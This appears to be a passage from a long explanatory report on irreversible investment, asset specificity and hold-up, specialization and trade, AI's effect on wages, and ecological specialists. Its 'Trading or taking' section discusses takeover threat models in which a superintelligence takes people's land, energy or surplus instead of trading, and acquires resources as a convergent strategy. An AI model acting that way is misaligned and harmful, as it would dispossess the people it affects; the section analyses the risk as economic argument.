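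Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten (2015), in *Stepwise Investment and Capacity Sizing under Uncertainty*, confirmed this result for projects of fixed size, but found that investing in steps is always better if the firm can also choose how much capacity to build. A firm that waits for a higher price builds a larger project, and they argue that being able to choose the size makes up for the extra cost of investing in steps.

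Their reversal seems to depend largely on their cost assumptions, however. In their numerical example, 10 units of capacity cost 800 in a single project but only 325 as two steps of 5 units each, because costs rise steeply with the size of each project. Building in steps has a higher total cost only because the firm then chooses to build more capacity. They expect the result to hold when large projects are cheaper per unit, but they do not analyse that case. The reversal is therefore convincing for projects that become harder to build as they grow, but less convincing for projects with the economies of scale that Kort and colleagues had in mind.

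### Dedicated capacity is cheaper

Building for one product can also save a firm enough money to justify building now instead of waiting. If a dedicated design cut the cost of the widget factory from 800 to below about 642 without reducing expected earnings, the firm should build at once.

Hagspiel, in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Product-Flexible and Dedicated Production Systems Under Demand Uncertainty*, studied what the firm gives up. A monopolist sells two products, one more profitable than the other, and demand for both rises and falls together. Flexibility helps even though demand never shifts from one product to the other. When demand is weak, a flexible firm can add the less profitable product and reach more customers instead of cutting the price of its main one.

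In one case of this model, the firm has 10 units of capacity, customers value the second product at 80% of the first, and the products compete only weakly. When demand is above 80, the firm makes only the better product, and flexibility adds nothing. At a demand of 40, it makes 7.5 units of the better product and 2.5 of the other and earns 310, compared with 300 from dedicated capacity. At a demand of 20, it earns 122.5 instead of 100. Flexible capacity therefore mostly protects the firm against weak demand. Hagspiel finds that flexibility is most valuable when uncertainty is high, the products are poor substitutes and their profits differ widely. Greater uncertainty also makes the firm invest later in either kind of capacity.

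### The race to build AI data centres

Technology companies give several of these reasons for their spending on AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, and early in 2026 it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and planned $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Much of this money goes to data centres and the computers in them.

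Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument in September 2025. He accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought it would be worse to plan for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three. The argument is that building takes time, so a company that waits may fall behind a rival.

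In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. This warning is consistent with the executives' view, because in a preemption trap each company would lose by holding back, yet together the companies build until none of them earns more than its costs.

Pichai also argued that Alphabet could find other uses for any infrastructure it did not need for AI. That protects a company well if it alone has overbuilt, but much less if the whole industry has spare capacity at once.

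## What do assets built for one use or one partner earn, and who captures it?

Having other uses for a data centre also protects its owner from its customers, because the owner can refuse a poor offer and find another customer. If an asset suits only one customer, its owner can't credibly threaten to refuse, and the customer may exploit this once the owner has spent the money.

Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when its owner moves it to another use or another partner. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) lists six kinds that the economist Oliver Williamson distinguished. The table gives an example of each.

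| Kind of specificity | What ties the asset down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | It is costly to move | A power plant next to a coal mine |
| Physical | Its design fits one product | A die that stamps doors for one car model |
| Human | People learned the skill with one partner | An engineer who knows one carmaker's procedures |
| Dedicated capacity | Other buyers don't need that much | A factory expanded to serve one large customer |
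| Temporal | Its output loses value if it is late | A press that prints a morning newspaper |
| Brand name | The reputation belongs to one name | Advertising for a restaurant chain |

### What a partner can take

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the term quasi-rent for what an asset earns above its value in its next best use. In the paper's example, a printer installs a press and serves a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and the equivalent of $4,000 a day to buy and install, so the printer just breaks even. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the printer moved it elsewhere. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 minus $1,500 minus $1,000, or $3,000 a day.

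The publisher may not be able to take all of this. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, the first must offer more than that, so it can take only about $2,000. If there is no second publisher nearby, the first could take the whole $3,000.

Economists call this hold-up. One party uses its partner's sunk investment to bargain for a larger share of what the investment earns. This can happen without a monopoly in the usual sense. Many printers may have competed for the publisher's business, with the winner earning only a normal return, but the publisher gains power over the printer once the press is in place.

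The printer can also hold up the publisher by threatening to stop work just before an edition is due. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A book can wait a few weeks, and a press anywhere in the country can print it. Magazines fall in between, and their publishers tend to sign long contracts with independent printers.

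### Why hold-up favours the general tool

Suppose a supplier can build one of two tools to make parts for a buyer. Each costs 60. The dedicated tool is worth 100 to the buyer and 10 on resale, while the general tool is worth 80 to the buyer and 50 on resale. The supplier and buyer agree on a price only after the tool is built, and they split equally the difference between its value to the buyer and its resale value.

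| | Dedicated tool | General tool |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | 100 | 80 |
| Worth elsewhere | 10 | 50 |
| Gain to split | 90 | 30 |
| Supplier receives | 10 + 45 = 55 | 50 + 15 = 65 |
| Supplier's profit after the cost of 60 | −5 | 5 |
| Buyer's profit | 45 | 15 |
| Total profit | 40 | 20 |

The cost of 60 doesn't affect the bargaining because the supplier has already spent it. A supplier who foresees this builds the general tool instead of the dedicated one, even though the dedicated tool would create twice as much total profit.

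Unlike the workshop choosing between two machines, the supplier faces no uncertainty, because both sides know what the tool will do. The supplier always uses the general tool for this buyer, so the tool's value elsewhere matters only because it helps the supplier negotiate a better price.

The equal split is an assumption, which Klein notes is common in theoretical models. With these numbers, the supplier would prefer the dedicated tool only if it could keep more than two-thirds of the gain. Klein and colleagues expect fear of hold-up to cause other waste. For example, a publisher that doesn't trust its printer may pay for standby presses it would not otherwise need.

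### How much value do specific assets lose?

The dedicated tool loses five-sixths of its cost if the supplier has to sell it elsewhere, and some real machines lose about as much. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California that closed or wound down after the Cold War. They could compare the sale price with the original cost for 127 items from one plant. After adjusting for age and price changes, they found that the equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

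The loss was larger for more specialized machines. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that a new machine that cost $100,000 would resell immediately for $59,000 if it were a forklift, $38,000 if it were an ordinary machine tool, and only $17,000 if it were a profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts large sections of wing or fuselage.

A machine loses value when its next user doesn't need some of its features. One company outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour and rented it to architects and bicycle helmet designers. Most of them needed only low speeds, so the tunnel's most expensive feature, its high speed, was worth nothing to them.

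Part of the loss came from the slump in aerospace, which left few firms wanting such equipment. Even so, other aerospace companies paid about 40% more than buyers outside the industry for comparable items. Ramey and Shapiro regard this premium as a lower bound on the value of specificity, because aerospace buyers would have paid more in normal times. By contrast, used airliners sold between 1978 and 1991, when air travel was growing, lost no significant value beyond what their age explained.

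Finding the right buyer takes time. The owner of one plant had plenty of cash and spent four months on private sales before holding an auction. Aerospace firms bought two-thirds, by value, of the equipment sold privately. Another plant's owner was heavily in debt, went straight to auction, and sold less than 5% of its equipment to aerospace firms. An owner who needs money quickly may therefore lose more on a specialized asset than one who can wait.

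A machine tied to one industry may still have several possible customers. If a plant with a profiler can make wings for another aircraft company, its present customer can push the price down only to that company's offer, as with the second publisher. So when an industry has several buyers, resale discounts overstate what a single partner could take.

Kermani and Ma also estimated how much owners would recover by selling inventory: 44% of book value in the average industry, from less than 20% for restaurants to almost 90% for car dealers. They found that uncertainty reduces investment more in industries where owners can recover less of their assets' value. By their estimates, the effect would disappear if owners could recover the full value. This supports the theory that firms wait because investments are hard to reverse.

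A company is usually worth more as a working business than as a collection of separate assets. Even for the median bankrupt company in Kermani and Ma's data, the working business was worth twice what its assets would fetch in liquidation. Some of the difference comes from skills and routines that nobody can sell separately.

Kermani and Ma estimated that companies recover an average of 25% of the book value of patents, brands and other intangible assets, but Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, found less than 3%. The earlier estimate included the sale value of intangibles that companies had developed themselves but left out most of what they had spent on them, because accounting rules keep that spending off the balance sheet. For the parent of American Airlines, this produced a recovery rate of 421%, which Payne-Mann and Sloan's correction lowers to 89%. They estimated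 the missing spending with rough rules, but the error they identified is clear and the correction is very large, so intangibles are probably among the most specific assets a company has.

### How partners protect specific investments

The buyer in the tool example also loses from hold-up. It would have earned 45 from the dedicated tool but earns only 15 from the general one, so it has good reason to give up some bargaining power in advance.

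The simplest safeguard is a long-term contract. If the two sides fix a price before the supplier builds, any price between 65 and 85 leaves both better off with the dedicated tool than with the general one. But no contract can cover everything that might happen, and lawsuits are slow. In the 1970s Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Klein and colleagues report that the lawsuits were still undecided almost three years later, and that customers who settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised.

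The buyer may also keep its word because it wants to do business again. Suppose the dedicated tool wears out every year and the two sides agree on a price of 75, which gives the buyer 25 a year. Once the supplier has built the tool, the buyer could force the price down to 55 and gain 20. If the supplier then built only general tools, the buyer would earn 15 a year from then on instead of 25. Losing 10 every year outweighs a single gain of 20 if the buyer's discount factor is above two-thirds. At 10% interest, the buyer should keep its promise unless the relationship has more than about a 27% chance of ending in any year.

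This reasoning fails if both sides know which year will be the last. The buyer would break its promise in that year, so the supplier would not trust it then, and the buyer would have nothing to lose by breaking its promise a year earlier. Klein and colleagues point out that being able to sell its reputation helps keep a firm honest, because a firm that cheats in its last deal gets less for its name.

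A partner can make an asset more specific on purpose. Tastee-Freez, an ice-cream chain, required its franchisees to buy all their machinery except a patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. Klein and colleagues think the chain did this to lower the machinery's resale value, so that franchisees would lose a lot if it expelled them for poor quality. The arrangement also left the franchisees more exposed to hold-up by the chain.

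Another remedy is for the buyer to own the tool. It then pays the 60 itself, keeps the full 100, and has nobody to bargain with over the tool. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, recalls learning from American businessmen in 1932 that customers sometimes bought specialized equipment and left it in the supplier's plant. The buyer can also take over the whole supplier. Klein and colleagues predict that firms will do this more often as quasi-rents grow, because contracts then become more expensive to write and enforce, while the cost of managing a larger firm stays about the same. But managers who no longer own the business have less reason to run it well.

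Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, developed this point into a theory of who should own what. They define ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, including whether to take an asset elsewhere. Suppose a machine's operator can spend 6 to learn a technique that adds 10 to what the machine earns from any customer, but only when that operator runs it. An operator who owns the machine could earn the extra 10 elsewhere, so they can insist on keeping all of it, and learning the technique is worthwhile. If the customer owns the machine, the operator gets only half of the 10, which is less than the 6 spent, so they don't learn it.

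Ownership affects the customer's investments in the opposite way, so according to the theory, the side whose investment matters more should be the owner. Ownership helps less if an investment is useful only with one partner, because then the right to take the machine elsewhere is worth little.

### Coal contracts and car suppliers

Firms seem to seek more protection when they have more at risk. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides committed for longer when specific investments were more important. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports that the average coal contract ran for about 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s, and that only about 15% of sales took place on the spot market.

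The link Joskow found between specificity and long contracts could run in either direction, because a utility may also invest more once it has a long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, used a change in the law to separate these two explanations. After amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 made some utilities' investments less specific, their contracts became shorter and more often set a fixed price. This is better evidence of cause and effect, because the change in specificity came from the law rather than from the contracts.

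Coal contracts show how firms protect specialized investments, but car suppliers better show what those investments earn. *Specialized Supplier Networks as a Source of Competitive Advantage* (Dyer, 1996) compared Nissan and Toyota with Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Carmakers and suppliers that had specialized more in working with each other performed better. Employees' skills specific to the partnership were associated with higher quality and faster development of new models. The comparison covers only five carmakers from two countries, so it can't rule out that other national differences explain the results.

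Comparing the same suppliers' work for different customers avoids much of this problem. Between 1990 and 1996, suppliers cut defects by 50% in the parts they made for Toyota but by only 26% in those for their largest American customer. They could not apply some of what they had learned with Toyota to their American work, partly because the American companies' procedures prevented it.

Toyota implicitly guaranteed its suppliers future business, and they invested in serving it. In the early 1990s, General Motors' purchasing chief, José Ignacio López, instead made suppliers bid for the same work over and over, sometimes in more than five rounds. GM saved $3 billion to $4 billion, according to estimates at the time. A carmaker can get such savings quickly from suppliers who have already invested, but those suppliers then have less reason to invest in its next model.

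### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up involves General Motors and Fisher Body, though the hold-up may never have happened. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher from losing its main customer after expanding its factories. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other customers.

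In Klein and colleagues' account, demand for closed cars then rose unexpectedly. General Motors thought it was paying too much, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors ended the dispute by merging with Fisher in 1926. Klein later added that Fisher had deliberately used too much labour and kept its plants far away, because every extra dollar of cost brought it 17.6 cents of profit.

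Coase rejected almost all of this. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, so in 1926 it bought only the rest. Fisher built its new plants near General Motors' own, including in Pontiac and St. Louis in 1922 and in five more cities in 1923. Members of the Fisher family also held senior posts at General Motors, which was unlikely to have promoted them if they had been cheating it. Coase concluded that there was "no evidence that a holdup occurred."

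Coase also cited A. O. Smith as a counterexample. The company made car frames, mainly for General Motors, and much of its equipment suited only General Motors' cars. Yet the two companies worked together for decades without merging.

Coase was not the only critic of the standard account. Langlois (2018), in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics*, counts at least five papers that attacked it in 2000. One of them, *The Fable of Fisher Body* by Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), found that the relationship before the merger showed trust rather than opportunism.

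Klein accepted that the new plants were near General Motors' but argued that the hold-up had taken another form. In 1922 Fisher used its reluctance to build them as a threat, and General Motors agreed to pay half the cost. The price formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned a higher return on its own money. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant costs 100 to build and 100 a year to run. The markup of 17.6 is a return of 17.6% if Fisher pays for the whole plant, but 35.2% if it pays for half. The promise that protected Fisher from hold-up also prevented General Motors from switching to another supplier.

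Coase saw the same payments as ordinary practice. Customers often paid for equipment that served only them, and Fred Fisher had suggested building plants on General Motors' land and leasing them to Fisher Body. The disagreement therefore depends on what the two companies expected in 1919. Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, argues that the payments went against the companies' original understanding, but that understanding is hard to verify after almost a century.

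In *Fisher Body revisited* (2006), Roider built a model in which rising demand for closed bodies leads to a merger, as Klein proposed. The model shows that Klein's explanation is coherent, but it doesn't establish that the merger happened for that reason.

Coase's evidence refutes the original story about distant plants. Klein's revised version is possible, but it gives little support to the idea that hold-up prevents useful investment, because Fisher built the plants anyway and the two companies mainly argued over who should pay. Klein identifies one real loss. In 1925 and 1926 the companies could not agree on a new plant in Flint, so Fisher kept supplying Buick from Detroit at a higher cost. Coase points out that Fisher also had other customers, whom it could serve more cheaply from Detroit. Fisher preferred a plant with several possible customers, like the supplier who built the general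 tool.

Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, explains the merger differently. General Motors had first invested in Fisher Body mainly to gain the brothers' skills, and by 1926 its managers feared that the brothers would leave. The merger gave General Motors the factories, but the brothers could still leave. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that in 1934, eight years after the merger, William du Pont described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up".

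## Why does trade make it pay to specialize rather than accumulate?

A producer with many possible customers is less vulnerable to hold-up than General Motors or Fisher Body was. Trade also lets the producer specialize and still have a variety of goods and services. A baker who makes only bread can sell it and buy shoes, dental care or a piano. Without trade, the baker would have to accumulate the tools and skills to provide all of these.

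Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), estimated that an untrained worker alone could scarcely make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. In a workshop that divided the job into about eighteen operations, ten men made 48,000 a day. Smith gave three reasons for the gain. Workers become more skilled by repeating one task, they save time switching between tasks, and people invent machines that let one worker do the work of many.

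These reasons apply even if workers are equally talented. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, assume that all workers start out identical. They argue that the differences specialization creates matter far more than the ones people are born with.

### When one party is better at everything

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The gain depends on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party does. Suppose a fast worker and a slow worker both need reports and machine parts.

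| | Reports per hour | Parts per hour | One report costs | One part costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worker | 10 | 20 | 2 parts | 1/2 report |
| Slow worker | 1 | 8 | 8 parts | 1/8 report |

The fast worker gives up fewer parts to make a report than the slow worker does, so the slow worker gives up less of a report to make a part. If each spends half of every hour on each good, together they make 5.5 reports and 14 parts an hour. If the slow worker makes only parts, the fast worker can make the other 6 in 18 minutes and write reports for the remaining 42. They then make 7 reports and the same 14 parts.

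Any price between 2 and 8 parts per report can leave both workers better off. At a price of 4, the slow worker trades 4 parts for a report and ends up with 1 report and 4 parts, instead of half a report and 4 parts. The fast worker ends up with 6 reports and 10 parts, instead of 5 reports and 10 parts. The lower the price, the more of the gain goes to the slow worker.

The workers gain from trade because they give up different numbers of parts to make a report. If the slow worker could make 1 report or 2 parts an hour, both workers would give up 2 parts per report, and neither would gain by trading.

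### What limits specialization?

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limits the division of labour, since a specialist needs enough customers. He expected industry to improve first along coasts and navigable rivers, where producers could reach more buyers by boat.

George Stigler applied this idea to firms in 1951. A firm does many jobs, and some of them would be cheaper on a larger scale. A specialist could do these jobs for all the firms in an industry, but Stigler argued that a small industry may have too little of such work to support one. Becker and Murphy find this explanation inadequate, because the specialist could also do other kinds of work.

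Becker and Murphy also question whether only the size of the market limited specialization in England's pin factories. If it had, the factories could have merged and divided the work more finely. They suggest that the cost of coordinating the larger workforce would have exceeded the gain.

In their model, a team of *n* people divides all the tasks equally, so a larger team means narrower jobs. Net output per member, *y*, is

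*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

Here *B* is what each member produces, which rises with general knowledge, *H*, and with team size. *C* is each member's share of the cost of coordination, including misunderstandings, shirking and hold-up, which all tend to get worse as the number of specialists grows. The team should expand until one more member would add as much to *C* as to *B*. If there are too few people to reach that point, the size of the market limits the team.

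Becker and Murphy also give a more specific version:

*y* = *AH*^γ*n*^θ − λ*n*^β

*A* is the level of technology, γ measures how much knowledge helps, and θ measures the gain from narrower jobs. λ sets the level of coordination costs, and β, which is larger than θ, sets how fast they rise. The best team size is

*n\** = (θ*AH*^γ/βλ)^(1/(β − θ))

The table shows example cases with θ = 1/2 and β = 1. In the first, *AH*^γ = 10 and λ = 1, and a person working alone would produce 9.

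| Case | Best team size | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | 25 |
| Only nine people in the market | 9 | 21 |
| Coordination costs double | about 6 | 12.5 |
| Knowledge doubles what specialists produce | 100 | 100 |

Knowledge has such a large effect because it makes each specialist more productive and also makes further specialization worthwhile. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why over 75% of American doctors specialized when they wrote, compared with probably no more than 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century. Coordination costs explain why most paediatricians still treat all childhood diseases. Parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, and with narrower specialists they would have to visit several to find out.

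These examples illustrate the theory better than they test it. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that market size could also explain many of them. Cities may have more specialists because they have more customers or because people who live close together can coordinate more easily.

### What self-sufficiency costs

Specialists depend on others for everything they don't make. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) presents a model in which specializing benefits countries only if they can trade. Isolated countries have to make whatever they consume, so they end up with similar, self-sufficient economies.

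Self-sufficiency is therefore a form of flexibility, but it can leave a worker with less. Suppose the slow worker needs sets of one report and four parts. Working alone, they can make two-thirds of a set in an hour. If they make only parts and trade half of them for reports at four parts each, they get a full set in the same time. But if trade stops and they can no longer write reports, their parts are useless.

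Specializing is then better if the chance that trade continues is above two-thirds, by the same rule as for the workshop's two machines. A worker who could immediately go back to writing reports should specialize whatever the risk that trade stops. Several trading partners also help, unless the same event would cut off all of them.

### The case that advanced AI would trade with people

Some writers conclude from Ricardo's theory that people would still have well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026.

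Suppose an AI doctor would produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, and a human doctor would produce $200. If the computing power for that appointment could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so it is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Noah Smith argues that this reasoning holds however much computing power there is, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. The argument depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people, such as computing power.

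Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose reducing the risk of conflict between people and AIs by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They expect these rights to lead to many small trades between the two, and argue that both sides would gain far more from trade than from war.

### What would an hour of human work earn?

Comparative advantage guarantees that the slow worker has something to sell, but not that selling it will earn a living wage. A fast worker can make in 24 minutes the 8 parts that the slow worker makes in an hour, so nobody will pay more for an hour of the slow worker's time than for 24 minutes of the fast worker's. If the fast worker is an AI that anyone can run for $100 an hour, the slow worker can earn at most $40 an hour. If the cost of running the AI falls to $1 an hour, that maximum falls to 40 cents, although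 the slow worker's comparative advantage is unchanged.

A person has a fixed number of hours, but an AI's owner can run more copies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment through comparative advantage* therefore objected that an AI is not a fixed-size entity like a person or a national economy. Noah Smith is right that computing power always has an opportunity cost, but if companies can keep building computers at a low cost, competition will keep the price of computing low too. A person competing with AI could then earn too little to afford food, even if the price of computing stays above zero.

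Matthew Barnett makes this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett uses a standard model in which output depends on labour, capital, land and technology. AI adds to the supply of labour and capital, but the supply of land is fixed. If land's exponent in the model is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital halves wages unless technology improves. Barnett thinks technology may raise wages for many years, but expects progress to slow as it approaches physical limits.

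In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AI removes this floor if it needs fewer resources than a person to do the same work. Barnett's personal guess, which is not a result of the model, is that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Barnett notes that people could live on other income, such as dividends or welfare.

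*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages. It assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that computing power keeps growing. If people alone did some kinds of work essential for growth, that work would hold back the rest. AI therefore ends up doing some of every essential kind of work, just as the fast worker went on making some parts. Each person then earns the most in the job that saves the most computing power, and the value of that computing power limits the wage.

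Labour's share of total income falls towards zero, but average wages end up at least as high as before AI. Restrepo shows the wage result by imagining a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If AI had lowered average wages below their earlier level, such a zone would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently.

The zone argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, they must compete with AI for it. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that wages and income from land together would still rise. That helps people only if they own the land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so full automation could leave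 them worse off than they are now.

Korinek and Suh (2024) find in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that automation can first raise wages and then lower them sharply once labour is no longer scarce.

### Where people may keep an advantage

Some work may remain expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that are easy for people but require enormous amounts of computing. People would keep these tasks, and a positive share of income, until there was enough computing power to automate them. They would keep them forever only if automation proved impossible or computing power stopped growing.

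People may also find work in coordination. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models teams in which a person who coordinates well can earn more than an AI that is far more competent at every task. In one example, as AI improves, wages fall both for human coordinators and for people who are better at the work itself. The coordinators move into AI teams and keep their jobs, while the others lose theirs.

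Time spent on coordination can also shift work from people to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that AI may do a step at which people have the comparative advantage, because of the steps around it. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person takes 5 minutes to check work handed over by an AI. The person could do the middle step in 3 minutes, which is quicker than checking the AI's version, but would then have to check the first and third steps separately, for a total of 13 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and rarely makes mistakes, the person can check only the final result, which takes 5 minutes.

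### Trading or taking

Ricardo's theory implies that trade is better for the stronger party than no trade, but it doesn't compare trade with taking what the weaker party owns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that a superintelligence could gain by trading with people, but objects that it might gain more by using their land and sunlight for its own purposes. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work wasn't necessarily worth the cost of keeping them.

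In the example with reports and parts, trade gains the fast worker one extra report an hour, which it could write in 6 minutes. If the land and energy that support the slow worker could run another copy of the fast worker for more than 6 minutes in each hour, the fast worker would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Losses from fighting would raise this threshold, but a much stronger party might not have to fight hard.

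*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests how weaker parties might protect themselves. In its model, people facing a superintelligence can produce zinc for trade or only enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the superintelligence steals it. If they produce only for themselves, it gets so little from stealing that it would rather ignore them. It does better by paying in advance for zinc they will deliver later, provided it doesn't discount the delayed gain too heavily. Withholding the surplus protects people only if the thief wants what they produce rather than the land they live on.

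For Salib and Goldstein, a key question is whether people will keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making some goods. People will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, but trade will help keep the peace only if what they sell is worth more to AIs than the resources they use, or if something else protects their property. Noah Smith also recognizes that AI and people compete for energy, and he favours limits on data centres. With such limits, people's safety would depend partly on governments rather than on trade.

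Ownership matters more if AI makes labour cheap. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation can shift scarcity to things such as land and energy connections, whose owners receive the income from them.

An AI that can copy itself may also need fewer trading partners. Its copies can divide up the work as Adam Smith's pin-makers did, and if they share a goal, they have less reason to shirk or exploit their dependence on one another. It can't copy the energy, land and chips they need, so it may accumulate those while specializing its labour. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists acquiring material resources as a plan that might serve almost any goal, but keeping "local organics" alive to trade with them as one that probably wouldn't.

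## Do specialist species out-compete generalists, and do they last as long?

People who specialize for trade can learn other work if the trade stops, but a species cannot choose to adapt. If the one plant a caterpillar species eats disappears, the species survives only if some members can live on something else and pass that ability to their offspring.

A species' niche breadth is the range of foods it can eat or conditions it can live in, which is broad for generalists and narrow for specialists. A specialist may out-compete generalists for food and space today but belong to a lineage that dies out sooner, so competitive success and long-term survival need separate evidence.

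### Levins's fitness sets

In *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968), the ecologist Richard Levins worked out when natural selection should favour a specialist. Suppose a species can live in forest or meadow. Its fitness in each habitat is the average number of offspring that survive to breed. Levins drew a graph with one axis for fitness in each habitat and plotted a point for every type of body or behaviour the species could evolve. Together, these points form the fitness set.

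Selection should push a species towards the outer edge of this set, because any type inside the edge loses to another type that does better in both habitats. A type on the edge can do better in one habitat only by doing worse in the other. The best point depends on the edge's shape and on how common each habitat is.

For example, suppose the edge follows this formula:

*F*^k + *M*^k = 10^k

*F* is fitness in the forest, *M* is fitness in the meadow, and *k* sets how severe the trade-off is. A pure forest specialist has a fitness of 10 in the forest and 0 in the meadow. If *k* is 2, the edge bulges outward, and a type that does equally well in both habitats has a fitness of 7.1 in each. If *k* is 1/2, the edge curves inward, and such a type has a fitness of only 2.5 in each. The table gives the average fitness of several types when animals spend different shares of their time in the forest.

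| Time in forest | Forest specialist | Balanced generalist, mild trade-off (*k* = 2) | Best type, mild trade-off (*k* = 2) | Balanced generalist, severe trade-off (*k* = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 2.5 |

When the trade-off is mild, the best type changes gradually as the forest spreads. At 70% forest, its fitness is 9.2 in the forest and still 3.9 in the meadow. When the trade-off is severe, the best type is always a specialist in the more common habitat, so it switches from a forest specialist to a meadow specialist if the forest shrinks from 51% to 49%.

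The workshop's machines follow the same pattern. The general machine earns 6 on either task, while a specialized one earns 10 on one task. If the workshop could buy a specialized machine for either task, the general one would be best when the chance of task A was between 40% and 60%. If the general machine earned less than 5, one of the specialized machines would always be at least as good.

Levins also distinguished environments by how individuals encounter the two habitats. An environment is fine-grained if each individual meets both habitats many times, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, as when a bird eats hundreds of seeds of two kinds every day. It is coarse-grained if each individual spends its whole life in one habitat, as when a caterpillar stays on the plant where it hatched.

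The averages in the table apply to a fine-grained environment. In a coarse-grained one, where whole generations face either a wet year or a dry one, a lineage's growth rates multiply from year to year. Selection therefore favours the highest geometric mean of fitness, and a pure specialist dies out in its first bad year. Levins found that when the trade-off is severe, a population in a coarse-grained environment can do best by containing both kinds of specialist instead of one compromise type. In *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?*, a review of research on specialization, Colles, Liow and Prinzing (2009) point out that some generalist species may be mixed in this way, using many foods because different individuals specialize in different ones.

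### Does a broad niche cost performance?

Levins's model shows what follows from a trade-off, but biologists have to test whether one exists. Microbes are convenient for such tests because they go through hundreds of generations in a few weeks.

*Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* (2022) describes microbes that evolved on fructose, galactose or a mixture of the two. Even in the mixture, where a generalist had the most to gain, the population produced specialists on each sugar but no generalist. On galactose alone, some strains at first improved without getting worse on fructose, but later gains on galactose always came with a loss on fructose.

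Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, found that whether adapting to one environment makes yeast worse in another depends on the stress. They grew 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days (about 500 generations). Some lineages had a constant dose of salt or copper, some had none, and others had a dose that changed every day. Yeast that adapted to high salt became worse at growing without it, and yeast that adapted to salt-free conditions became worse at tolerating it. But yeast that adapted to high copper did not generally become worse at growing without it, and yeast that evolved without copper often became better at growing with it.

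Most lineages exposed to changing doses lost some performance as they gained breadth. A few became generalists without this loss, and some of these outperformed the specialists in the specialists' own conditions. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that changing conditions can help a population evolve solutions that are hard to reach under constant ones.

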